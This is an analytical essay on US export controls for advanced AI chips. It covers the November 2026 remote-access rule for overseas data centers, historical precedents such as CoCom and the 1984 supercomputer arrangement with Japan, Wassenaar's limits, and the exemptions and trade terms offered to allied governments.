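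BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is milder than a presumption of denial. It has not yet had time to show what it will approve, but its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China gives some idea. One condition of approval under that policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), was that chip recipients screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could reasonably ask the same of data centers elsewhere.

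Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". BIS also gave certain shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive.

### An example in Japan

Suppose a Japanese company orders 1,000 B200s for a data center near Osaka in January 2027. The company has no Chinese parent, and its customers are Japanese universities and game studios. The supplier should ask about those customers, but it does not need a licence under either control.

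In May the company rents 200 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou firm that wants to train a chatbot. The company still does not need a licence. The subsidiary counts as Chinese, but the headquarters test should not apply because the subsidiary is renting the chips rather than acquiring them, and 200 chips provide only 7,200,000 TPP.

In September the subsidiary asks for another 200 chips, which would bring its total to 14,400,000 TPP. The Japanese company now needs US government permission to expand a service it provides in Japan with machines it already owns.

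US jurisdiction here rests on how the EAR define an in-country transfer: a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Under this definition, the Japanese company "transfers" chips by accepting the new work, even though the chips never leave their racks. In everyday language a transfer requires someone to hand something over, so the EAR definition gives BIS more reach over foreign cloud companies than the ordinary meaning would.

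The company has few ways around the requirement. If it moves half the work to a connected site in Fukuoka, the two sites count as one. If the Hangzhou firm rents through a Korean reseller, it still has indirect access. The company could refuse the extra business and cap the customer at 333 chips, or accept the business if the customer wanted the chips only to run recommendations for an online shop.

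Suppose BIS grants a licence for the larger service, and the company orders 500 more chips for its Japanese customers. Read literally, section 744.24 applies because of what the data center does, regardless of which chips the Chinese customer uses, so a supplier that knew about the Hangzhou firm would seem to need a licence for the new chips too. This is probably the strongest reason for an operator to keep its Chinese customers in a separate facility.

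The same section seems to have no effect on a data center in Virginia. BIS's rule controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. An ally that adopted a matching restriction on its own data centers would be limiting a business that the rule does not restrict in the United States.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS also began to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to places where the chips are not allowed. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Brazil is a major non-NATO ally.

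This control is list-based, so a supplier needs a licence to send even a single advanced chip to a Malaysian university with no foreign customers.

A US cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia does not need a licence under the five-country requirement, provided that the supplier files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion covers companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. BIS does not describe any similar exclusion from section 744.24, so the US company would apparently still need a licence to rent 400 of its Malaysian B200s to a firm in Hangzhou.

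The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both jobs, so the choice makes little difference.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include several Gulf states. The rule also changed how chip factories and packaging firms screen their customers. These firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country subject to the licence requirements. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC, and it probably affects designers in Singapore and Malaysia too, since those countries are now subject to the requirements.

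### What BIS says about other governments

BIS warns that it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider a range of consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips going there;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

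BIS can add licence requirements and put companies on the Entity List under its ordinary powers, so those threats are easier to carry out than restrictions on a whole country's imports. Because ECRA governs exports, import restrictions would probably require another law and a decision above BIS.

BIS does not define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. A government that knew of a smuggling ring and did nothing would presumably be tolerating evasion, but it is much less clear that a government does so merely by having no law against renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS threatens consequences for tolerating evasion but does not say that a country must adopt a matching control to avoid them. An ally might still conclude that having its own control was the safest way to show good faith.

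In its summary and opening explanation of the rule, BIS describes consultation within the US government but does not mention consulting allies or the duty in section 4812(b)(3) to seek their cooperation. Its press release does not mention allies either. US officials may have spoken to other governments in private, and the President can still comply with the duty by approaching them now that the rule is in force. But other governments had little time to react to the published text, which BIS released on 16 November and brought into force three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on ECRA to skip advance notice and comment.

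Allied governments may also find it hard to know whom to talk to in Washington. BIS normally drafts chip rules and then consults other departments, but its press release said that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes him, via The Wall Street Journal, as saying it showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". BIS would normally explain the rule to foreign regulators and decide licence applications, but it may not be the rule's strongest supporter.

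### Legal and industry objections

The main legal difficulty is that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving customers remote access to chips, even in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. The law firm believes the new rule narrows BIS's old position considerably but does not entirely abandon it.

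BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Sending the chips to a Chinese-owned company already required a licence, and the new rule limits the same company's ability to use them remotely. BIS can also argue that it is still regulating chips, not services. This argument is fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve Chinese customers. It is weaker for the Japanese company in September, because only the service changes.

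According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments to which Chinese companies had remote access. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties if BIS believes that some of those deployments were already illegal. If their services were lawful, they need only obtain a licence to continue or stop.

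The immediate problem for companies is that suppliers and lenders may pull back further than the rule requires. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an early December article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, described the supply chain and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China". According to a summary of the article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the newsletter tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The newsletter also reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that lenders had paused related loans. These reports come from a single industry source, and some of the halted business may resume once BIS starts issuing licences. But if they are roughly right, data centers in those countries have already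 lost hardware or finance, whether or not they ever had Chinese customers.

The newsletter also expects Chinese AI companies to adapt by training their models in China and running them abroad. That would help foreign data centers serve Chinese customers under the rule only if those customers stayed under the threshold or obtained licences, because BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), published four days before BIS released the rule, supported some restrictions on China but warned that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests".

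In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step." EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Singapore said only that it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

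BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites. Foreign governments can also comment, and both details will matter to any government considering a similar rule.

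## Export control regimes, their limits and proposals for a smaller one

The United States has usually worked through a multilateral group to get other governments to adopt its export controls. The main one was CoCom from 1949 to 1994 and has been the Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996. Wassenaar's members could in principle agree on a technical threshold for AI chips, but they are much less likely to agree on a rule about Chinese-owned customers. Russia, a member, has been blocking even technical additions. Some current and former American officials therefore want a smaller group.

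### CoCom

CoCom began as a British and French initiative. In 1949, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic weapon, the two governments gave their neighbours a proposed list of goods to restrict. American officials were happy to let them lead because they thought a European proposal was more likely to succeed. By January 1950 nine governments had agreed on lists, and CoCom eventually had 17 members.

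Like its successors, CoCom was informal and could not punish its members. Its delegates met in Paris to agree on what to control. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), they kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and reviewed them on a four-year cycle. Any member could block a decision by objecting. The members never published the lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing national ones. Casey explains that secrecy helped European governments that could not have defended a public embargo at home, and let them deny taking part if Moscow threatened to retaliate.

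For the most sensitive goods, a member that wanted to sell to a proscribed country had to ask all the others for a "general exception", and any of them could veto the sale. The United States could stop a French company from selling an advanced computer in Prague, and France could do the same to an American company. The other members noticed that the United States asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes.

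CoCom was most cohesive in the early 1950s. After the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, European governments accepted an embargo that went well beyond weapons, although they depended on trade with the East far more than the United States did. By the middle of the decade, these governments had pressed CoCom to release some goods, and for most of its remaining life it controlled only those with a clear military use. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, credit CoCom for the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed. The poor technology is weak evidence that the controls worked, since central planning would explain much of it.

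CoCom's best-known failure is the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. CoCom's members had agreed to prohibit such sales, but Toshiba Machine got a licence by describing the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model, and nobody checked the machines. The sale became a public scandal only in 1987.

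In January 1988 CoCom set up a working group on a common standard of licensing and enforcement. Members insisted that their systems be equally effective but not identical, which made it hard to say which systems were deficient. The same difficulty would arise if allies today promised end-use controls "comparable" to US controls.

### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

In March 1984, senior US officials discussed a gap in the controls on supercomputers. CoCom could keep the machines out of the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists could still run programs on them in other countries. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified memos, records the officials' view that restricting sales was futile if this access continued. Only Japan and the United States made supercomputers at the time, so Washington asked Japan for an agreement.

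Japan agreed to attach a clause to its foreign sales barring "COCOM proscribed nationals" from access, and the United States attached the same condition to its own sales. The clause applied to every export, including those to friendly countries, and covered Chinese as well as Soviet nationals. West Germany also took part, and the governments kept the arrangement secret.

The 1984 clause was an early end-use control on computing power. In one respect it was stricter than section 744.24, the remote-access rule of November 2026, because it allowed proscribed nationals no computing time, while section 744.24 applies only above its TPP threshold. It was also easier to apply, since a passport shows nationality, while a cloud customer's ultimate owner may be hidden behind several holding companies. There were also few machines to watch, with only 109 American-made supercomputers in the world outside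 the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States. Japan enforced its side partly through visas and had refused about three dozen applications by August 1985.

The United States had no equivalent rule at home. Scientists from proscribed countries had spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, and the owners of two private machines leased time to any customer. When the subject came up in the talks, US negotiators said it was under review. An options paper of August 1985 warned that Washington could not keep imposing full restrictions on sales abroad if proscribed nationals could readily get even indirect access in the United States.

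Officials met that month to settle a domestic policy but only partly succeeded. Most agencies supported a ban on access to government-owned machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office reserved judgment. The group decided to consult academics before settling the policy for universities and companies. The National Science Foundation also objected that there were too many remote terminals to secure them all, and the group sent that question back for more work. Section 744.24 leaves a similar gap for chips that stay in the United States, and an ally could reasonably raise the issue again.

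The White House publicly described the arrangement in June 1991. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For countries of security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments required strict safeguards against misuse and consulted each other before each export. They also hoped to bring in European countries that were starting to make supercomputers.

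The fullest account of the safeguards is a later American one, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), published by BIS under its former name. It lists 36 conditions from which officials could choose for each licence. The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan, and the buyer's government had to certify it. A buyer might have to promise to:

- give restricted nationals no passwords or computing time, and do no work on their behalf;
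- keep logs of who used the machine, when and for how long, and report on its use every month;
- allow no outside network connection or remote terminal without US permission;
- let security staff inspect programs and halt a run in progress;
- pay for a quarterly audit by an independent consultant;
- admit US officials or the exporter for an inspection at short notice, at least once a year.

A university might also have to set up a panel of its own experts to review every request to use the machine. Banks, insurers and reservation systems usually faced fewer requirements. By 1996 the restrictions on foreign nationals no longer covered people from China or Russia, only those from seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

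Conditions like these have little effect if the importing government does not allow checks. China did not allow US inspectors to make checks after delivery until 1998. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 evaded US licensing rules to acquire 16 IBM computers, and Russia agreed to move them to a commercial center in the same town only after two years of negotiation. For AI chips, an ally could contribute most through its inspectors and courts, even if it adopted none of the US thresholds.

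The arrangement also required Japan and the United States to keep their thresholds aligned. In 1993 the United States relaxed the control by raising its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan, which wanted to keep the control, protested and raised its own only to 1,500. Before President Clinton announced a further loosening in October 1995, the State Department proposed ending the agreement unless Japan accepted a suitable level, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*.

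McLoughlin and Fergusson put a typical new desktop computer of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), thirty to sixty times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. Any threshold set in total processing performance (TPP) is likely to become outdated in the same way.

Part of the method remains in US law. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still requires applications to send a high-performance computer to certain countries to include a safeguard plan signed by the end user.

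### How a Wassenaar proposal becomes law

The search for a replacement for MTOPS shows how a proposal moves through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the US Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the measure in 2004 and found that it treated clusters of cheap, widely available processors as equal to specially built vector machines, which mattered more for national security. The agencies wanted a measure that distinguished between the two. The result, adjusted peak performance, counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and weights them by 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for an ordinary one. A vector machine therefore scores three times as high as an ordinary one that performs the same number of these calculations per second.

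A proposal like this goes first to Wassenaar's Experts Group, where technical officials argue over definitions and numbers. The Netherlands, home to a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, was to chair the group in 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2024). If no government objects, the proposal goes to the annual plenary, which adopted the new computer measure in December 2005. The measure did not bind exporters until their own governments changed the law, which the United States did in April 2006.

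That took about two years from the first review, with no government determined to stop it. National law can also lag after a plenary has agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not add a higher computer threshold from the December 2015 plenary to US regulations until September 2016. AI chip rules have changed faster. If the United States had proposed its October 2022 chip thresholds to Wassenaar immediately, the plenary could realistically have adopted them in December 2023, two months after BIS replaced them.

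The procedure suits a technical threshold because governments give up little by agreeing to one. Engineers can settle how to measure a processor without discussing China, and a listing does not oblige any member to refuse a sale, since each government decides its own licence applications. Germany could list an AI chip and then approve every sale to China without breaking a Wassenaar rule. Casey writes that if another member had already refused the same sale, Germany would have to consult it but could then go ahead.

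To adopt a headquarters test, Wassenaar's members would have to agree to target particular states, which they deliberately left out of the arrangement. The founding documents say that it is not "directed against any state or group of states" and should not impede "bona fide civil transactions". A Hangzhou company that rents chips in Osaka to train a chatbot appears to be carrying out a civil transaction, but the American rule restricts the transaction because of where the company is headquartered. The US list behind the headquarters test, Country Group D:5, also includes Russia, a Wassenaar member, which would therefore have to consent to a control on its own companies.

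Wassenaar's members have occasionally agreed on particular destinations and end uses. At the start, the United States insisted that every member have a policy against supplying arms and sensitive technology for military purposes to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 the members agreed to require a licence for unlisted goods when their authorities notify the exporter that the goods are for military use in a country under certain arms embargoes. This is the closest Wassenaar has come to a common catch-all control, but it would not cover sales to a commercial AI company.

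### Russia's veto and the lists outside Wassenaar

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has used the consensus rule to block several additions to the control lists, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Enlargement has also stalled. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Albania's application is blocked too, though the European Commission did not say who is blocking it.

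In January 2024 US and EU officials discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports the talks and gives the arrangement's membership as 42. Expulsion would be awkward because Russia could presumably object.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions. Its members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 for their 29th plenary, under a Japanese chair, and updated the control lists again, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). SIPRI describes recent updates across the export control regimes as incremental. Russia evidently does not block every change, so the deadlock is partial, but a proposal that matters to the contest over advanced chips is unlikely to be adopted.

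The deadlock also weakens ECRA's procedure for emerging technologies, which relies on the Secretary of State's proposals to the regimes. Russia can block any of these proposals at Wassenaar, and the American control then remains unilateral unless other governments adopt it separately.

Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Japan put items such as quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment on their national lists, and the United States published its own version in September 2024. The EU followed with its common list, which the European Commission normally updates to match what the regimes have decided. In 2025 the Commission also added items that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar lists but that EU members had been willing to control. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*.

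This comes close to Wassenaar minus one without expelling Russia. It works because the governments had already largely agreed on the technical descriptions, and because an item on the EU list needs a licence for every destination outside the Union, so no government has to name China. For the same reason, it does not solve the end-use problem. An ally can copy the description of a chip without deciding whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may buy it, let alone rent it.

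### Proposals for a new body

Dissatisfaction with Wassenaar dates almost from its founding. In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee called it "the least effective" of the regimes and encouraged the United States to take part in new ones. That July, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls said he was exploring an arrangement among a few key countries. After the attacks of 11 September, Washington shifted its focus to terrorists and other non-state actors, for which Wassenaar was better suited.

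The idea returned with the chip controls. In "CoCom's Daughter", a May 2022 article, Kevin Wolf, a former Assistant Secretary of Commerce, and Emily Weinstein, a technology policy researcher, argued for a new regime among "techno-democracies". The older regimes exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons. A new one could also address China's military use of commercial technology and the use of technology in human rights abuses. The coalition that had just formed to restrict exports to Russia suggested that governments could act together quickly outside the old regimes. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, also wanted a "fifth regime" alongside the existing four.

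Wolf had also suggested a less ambitious approach, in which a core of Wassenaar members would first agree among themselves on new items to control. He proposed it in 2021 in testimony to a congressional commission, which Casey quotes. The approach needs no new institution and resembles what governments have since done with quantum computers.

Members of any such body would need to agree on what they were trying to prevent, and CoCom's history is discouraging. Its broadest embargo followed a war and the development of a Soviet nuclear bomb, and a 1992 study correctly predicted that CoCom would not long outlive the Soviet military threat. Today's allies may agree that Chinese weapons laboratories should not have advanced chips. But Section 744.24 goes much further and covers ordinary Chinese companies, while the United States itself considers some sales of AI chips to China case by case.

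That American policy raises the question of who would have a vote in a smaller regime. Under CoCom's rule on general exceptions, Japan or the Netherlands could have vetoed an American sale of Nvidia H200s to a Chinese buyer. Washington seems very unlikely to accept such a veto now. But without some say over American decisions, allies would be agreeing to follow whatever rules BIS published. They objected to a similar arrangement in 1982, when the United States applied its controls abroad to stop equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, although West European countries had already signed contracts to take part. The National Academies concluded that the episode damaged long-standing commercial relationships.

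A closed group would also have less legitimacy with countries outside it. Many countries that belong to none of the four regimes use the regimes' lists to meet a UN Security Council obligation to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. They can present this as compliance with a neutral standard. A list written by a dozen rich countries to slow China would be much harder for Malaysia or Brazil to adopt. CoCom's members partly avoided this problem by saying little publicly about the group, but BIS publishes its rules, and companies have to be able to read them.

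Which countries should belong depends on the kind of control. A group for chipmaking equipment could be tiny, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make much of the most important equipment. A group for AI chips would need Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. Controls on remote access would involve a different set of countries, since a Chinese company can rent computing power wherever there is a large data center. These countries include Malaysia and the Gulf states, which profit from the business and are not US treaty allies.

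CoCom asked countries like these for import certificates, controls on reexports and on their own sales of the same goods, and help with inspections and enforcement. In return, the United States offered easier licensing, which it granted in stages. By the end of 1990, Finland and Switzerland had received most of the available benefits, while Singapore had received only two. The other members offered no comparable reward, and a country that refused faced no real penalty. A modern version could use access to chips as the reward, but it would again depend almost entirely on what the United States was willing to offer.

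Some allies may prefer not to have a new regime. Wolf said in a 2022 interview that some governments resent the reach of US law over their companies, while others welcome it because they lack the legal authority or political will to impose the controls themselves. The foreign direct product rule gives the second group the controls without requiring them to vote for them or answer to Beijing for them. If these governments joined a regime, they could no longer blame the controls on the United States.

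### The AI Action Plan and Pax Silica

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new plurilateral controls covering the whole range of AI technology, and said the United States should not rely solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". It evidently meant the existing export control regimes, although they are not treaty bodies. The plan called for the State Department to write a diplomatic strategy for an AI alliance that would induce allies to adopt complementary export controls. If allies supplied what the United States withheld, the plan suggested using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which punish one country for its dealings with another.

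This plan fits the duty in ECRA to seek consistent controls from other governments, but it is less promising as an offer to allies. Under the plan, plurilateral controls would include all existing and future US controls, so an ally would in effect be agreeing to rules that BIS had not yet written. The plan included no body in which allies could vote on those rules.

The closest thing to a new grouping so far is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then.

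The declaration refers only in general terms to protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern. It is not legally binding and contains no control list, licensing policy or rule about end users, so it created no export control commitment that an exporter or a court could apply. Signing it has not guaranteed easier access to American chips either. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS put Singapore on the list of five countries that need a licence to receive them.

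## Exemptions and trade terms offered to governments that match US controls

The United States can reward a government for matching its export controls without creating a new body. Since 2022 BIS has written exemptions for such governments into its regulations, and in 2025 the Trump administration began using tariffs and large supplies of AI chips as well. In every case an American official decides whether the other government has done enough. The offers have worked best when they gave an ally's officials back a decision that BIS had just claimed.

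### The coalition against Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS began requiring a licence to send Russia a wide range of electronics, computers, sensors and aircraft parts. It also extended the requirement to many goods made abroad with American software or tools by writing two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for Russia generally and one for its military.

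BIS then exempted countries that had committed to "substantially similar" controls under their own laws. Without the exemption, a German firm that used American software to design a machine-tool controller would have needed permission from BIS to sell it to Russia, in addition to meeting German and EU requirements. Because Germany was exempt, only the German authorities had to decide. The exemption did not cover American-made goods, so a German dealer still needed a US licence to send an American oscilloscope to Moscow.

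To qualify, a government had to commit to rules similar to those of the US, but not identical to them. BIS could grant a full or partial exemption and could end it by amending the list. ECRA shields most BIS rules from court review, so exporters in a country removed from the list would have had little recourse.

South Korea is the best evidence that the exemption changed a government's behaviour. It was missing from the first list, so its electronics companies might have had to ask Washington for permission to ship Korean products. Within about ten days, Seoul had promised its own controls and BIS had added South Korea to the list. Most of the other 36 governments in Casey's count would probably have restricted trade with Russia anyway because of the invasion, so for them the exemption mainly determined which government would handle the licensing.

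The coalition stopped its members from backfilling but could not stop non-members, and Russia kept buying Western chips through traders in places such as China and Hong Kong.

Allies would find AI chip controls harder to match than the Russia controls. In 2022 they mostly had to restrict listed goods going to Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine. The headquarters test would require them to restrict sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, including within their own borders.

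### A licence exception for items that partners also control

By 2024 several allies had put quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment on their national lists, because Russia was blocking such additions at Wassenaar. The United States followed that September with an interim final rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a trade law firm's summary, it imposed worldwide controls on:

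- quantum computers and related equipment;
- machines for making advanced semiconductors;
- technology for gate all-around transistors, a newer design used in high-performance chips;
- equipment for printing metal parts.

The worldwide licence requirement included allies, so an American company needed a licence to send a quantum computer to Oxford unless it could use a new licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). The exception applies if the destination country has adopted an equivalent control on the same item. BIS decides this item by item, so Britain could qualify for quantum computers without qualifying for metal printers. BIS publishes the results in a table on its website, which it can change without amending the regulations, so it can grant or withdraw the benefit quickly.

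IEC offers a different benefit from the Russia rules. It makes trade among the partners easier, which is useful in small industries whose parts cross several borders, but it does not give Britain any more say over sales to China.

IEC probably rewarded existing controls more than it led governments to adopt new ones, since Britain, Japan and others had adopted theirs before it existed. The EU added similar items to its common list in 2025, but the deadlock at Wassenaar explains that at least as well as IEC does.

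The method also depends on having two control lists to compare. Officials can check whether Japan's entry for a quantum computer describes the same machine as the American one. End-use controls are much harder to compare, because two laws with the same wording can produce very different results depending on what officials ask exporters to find out.

### The December 2024 exclusions

In December 2024 BIS applied a version of the Russia method to chipmaking equipment. Its new foreign direct product rules extended US jurisdiction to many machines made outside the United States and bound for China. BIS said the rules were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain destinations or by certain companies (Bureau of Industry and Security 2024).

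BIS excluded shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had already adopted their own equipment controls. A Japanese company shipping a covered machine from Japan to Shanghai therefore needed a Japanese licence but not an American one under these rules. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. The exclusion depended on where the shipment started, so a Dutch company shipping a machine from Taiwan would apparently still have needed a US licence.

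The criteria for this list are not obvious, but it seems to reflect which governments Washington trusted, or did not need to worry about, more than whether their rules matched the American controls. New Zealand was on the list, although it has no significant chip equipment industry and had no reason to copy those controls. The list left out South Korea, a treaty ally with several equipment makers.

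The exclusion was still valuable to Japan and the Netherlands because their ministries kept the final decision on sales by some of their most important companies. They could expect to lose that power if they loosened their controls, since BIS could remove either country by amending the list. But an exclusion like this can leave gaps, because it allows any sale that the ally's narrower rules permit.

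### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made access to AI chips depend on a country's status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to build secure ecosystems for the "responsible diffusion" of AI. The rule required a licence for the most advanced chips for every destination, then relaxed that requirement by country tier.

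The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Companies headquartered there could buy chips with few limits for use in those countries. The last tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS would presumably refuse a licence. Most countries were in between, and BIS capped how much computing power each of them could import through ordinary licences.

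The cap was 790,000,000 TPP per country through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time or 21,900 of the newer B200s. The AI company xAI had already installed about 100,000 of the older chips at one site in Memphis. Small orders and chips for companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count towards the cap.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described two kinds of advance approval. Only companies headquartered in first-tier countries could apply for "universal" approval, which would have let them build data centers in many countries under one authorisation. Companies with this approval had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Companies from middle-tier countries could seek only "national" approval, which covered one country at a time and had its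 own limits.

A middle-tier government could also double its national cap by signing an arrangement with the United States to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. This was BIS's clearest offer to date of computing power in return for matching controls. The US government would have chosen which governments to sign with and decided whether they had met their commitments.

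Allies objected mainly to how the rule sorted countries into tiers. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Goods generally move freely within the EU, so a German company can send servers to Poland as easily as to Bavaria, but under the rule the shipment to Poland could have needed American permission. The European Commission complained on the day BIS announced the rule. Poland, a NATO member with heavy defense spending, was among the governments that resented being placed in the middle tier, which also included Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. A country's tier also did not depend closely on its export control law, so a government in a lower tier could not tell which law to pass to move up.

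BIS later made the same objection. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as the risk-intelligence company Kharon reported.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. GAO's *B-337935* found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

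BIS had promised a replacement for the old rule. It sent one to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS formally rescinded the old rule only in November 2026, in the remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the old rule's licence exception for manufacturing advanced computing items and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Allies therefore lost their favourable tier but remained subject to the US jurisdiction that had come with it.

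The new rule still treats some countries differently but gives them no way to qualify for better treatment. A Japanese cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia now needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor only has to make sure its supplier files reports. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both could have applied for the universal approval.

### Malaysia's promise to align

On 26 October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur. Most of it concerns tariffs, farm goods and technical standards, but in Article 5.2 Malaysia makes the broadest promise on export controls that any government has recently made to the United States.

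Under Article 5.2(1), Malaysia "shall, through its domestic regulatory process," cooperate with the United States in controlling sensitive technology through the existing multilateral regimes, "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States," and make sure its companies do not backfill or undermine those controls. These commitments are mandatory, and because the second applies to "all" unilateral controls, it covers end-use controls as well as lists.

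How far Malaysia must align with US export controls is less certain, for two reasons. "In force" could mean the controls in force when the parties signed, or those in force at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia agreed to align with the remote-access rule more than a year before BIS published it. "Align" is also vague. Article 5.1, on import restrictions, requires Malaysia to adopt or maintain a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable. The parties did not use that phrase for export controls, so Malaysia could argue that it need only avoid working against the US rules.

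The other paragraphs of Article 5.2 are weaker. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List or US sanctions lists, as far as its own laws allow. It must also "explore" a system for screening foreign investment. The agreement sets no deadline for either, although it gives Malaysia two years to ban imports made with forced labor.

Article 5.2(4) sets out what Malaysia gets in return for cooperating on security. If the United States determines that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its own export controls and investment reviews. The United States does not have to act on that determination, so a Malaysian data center could not use this clause to demand a licence.

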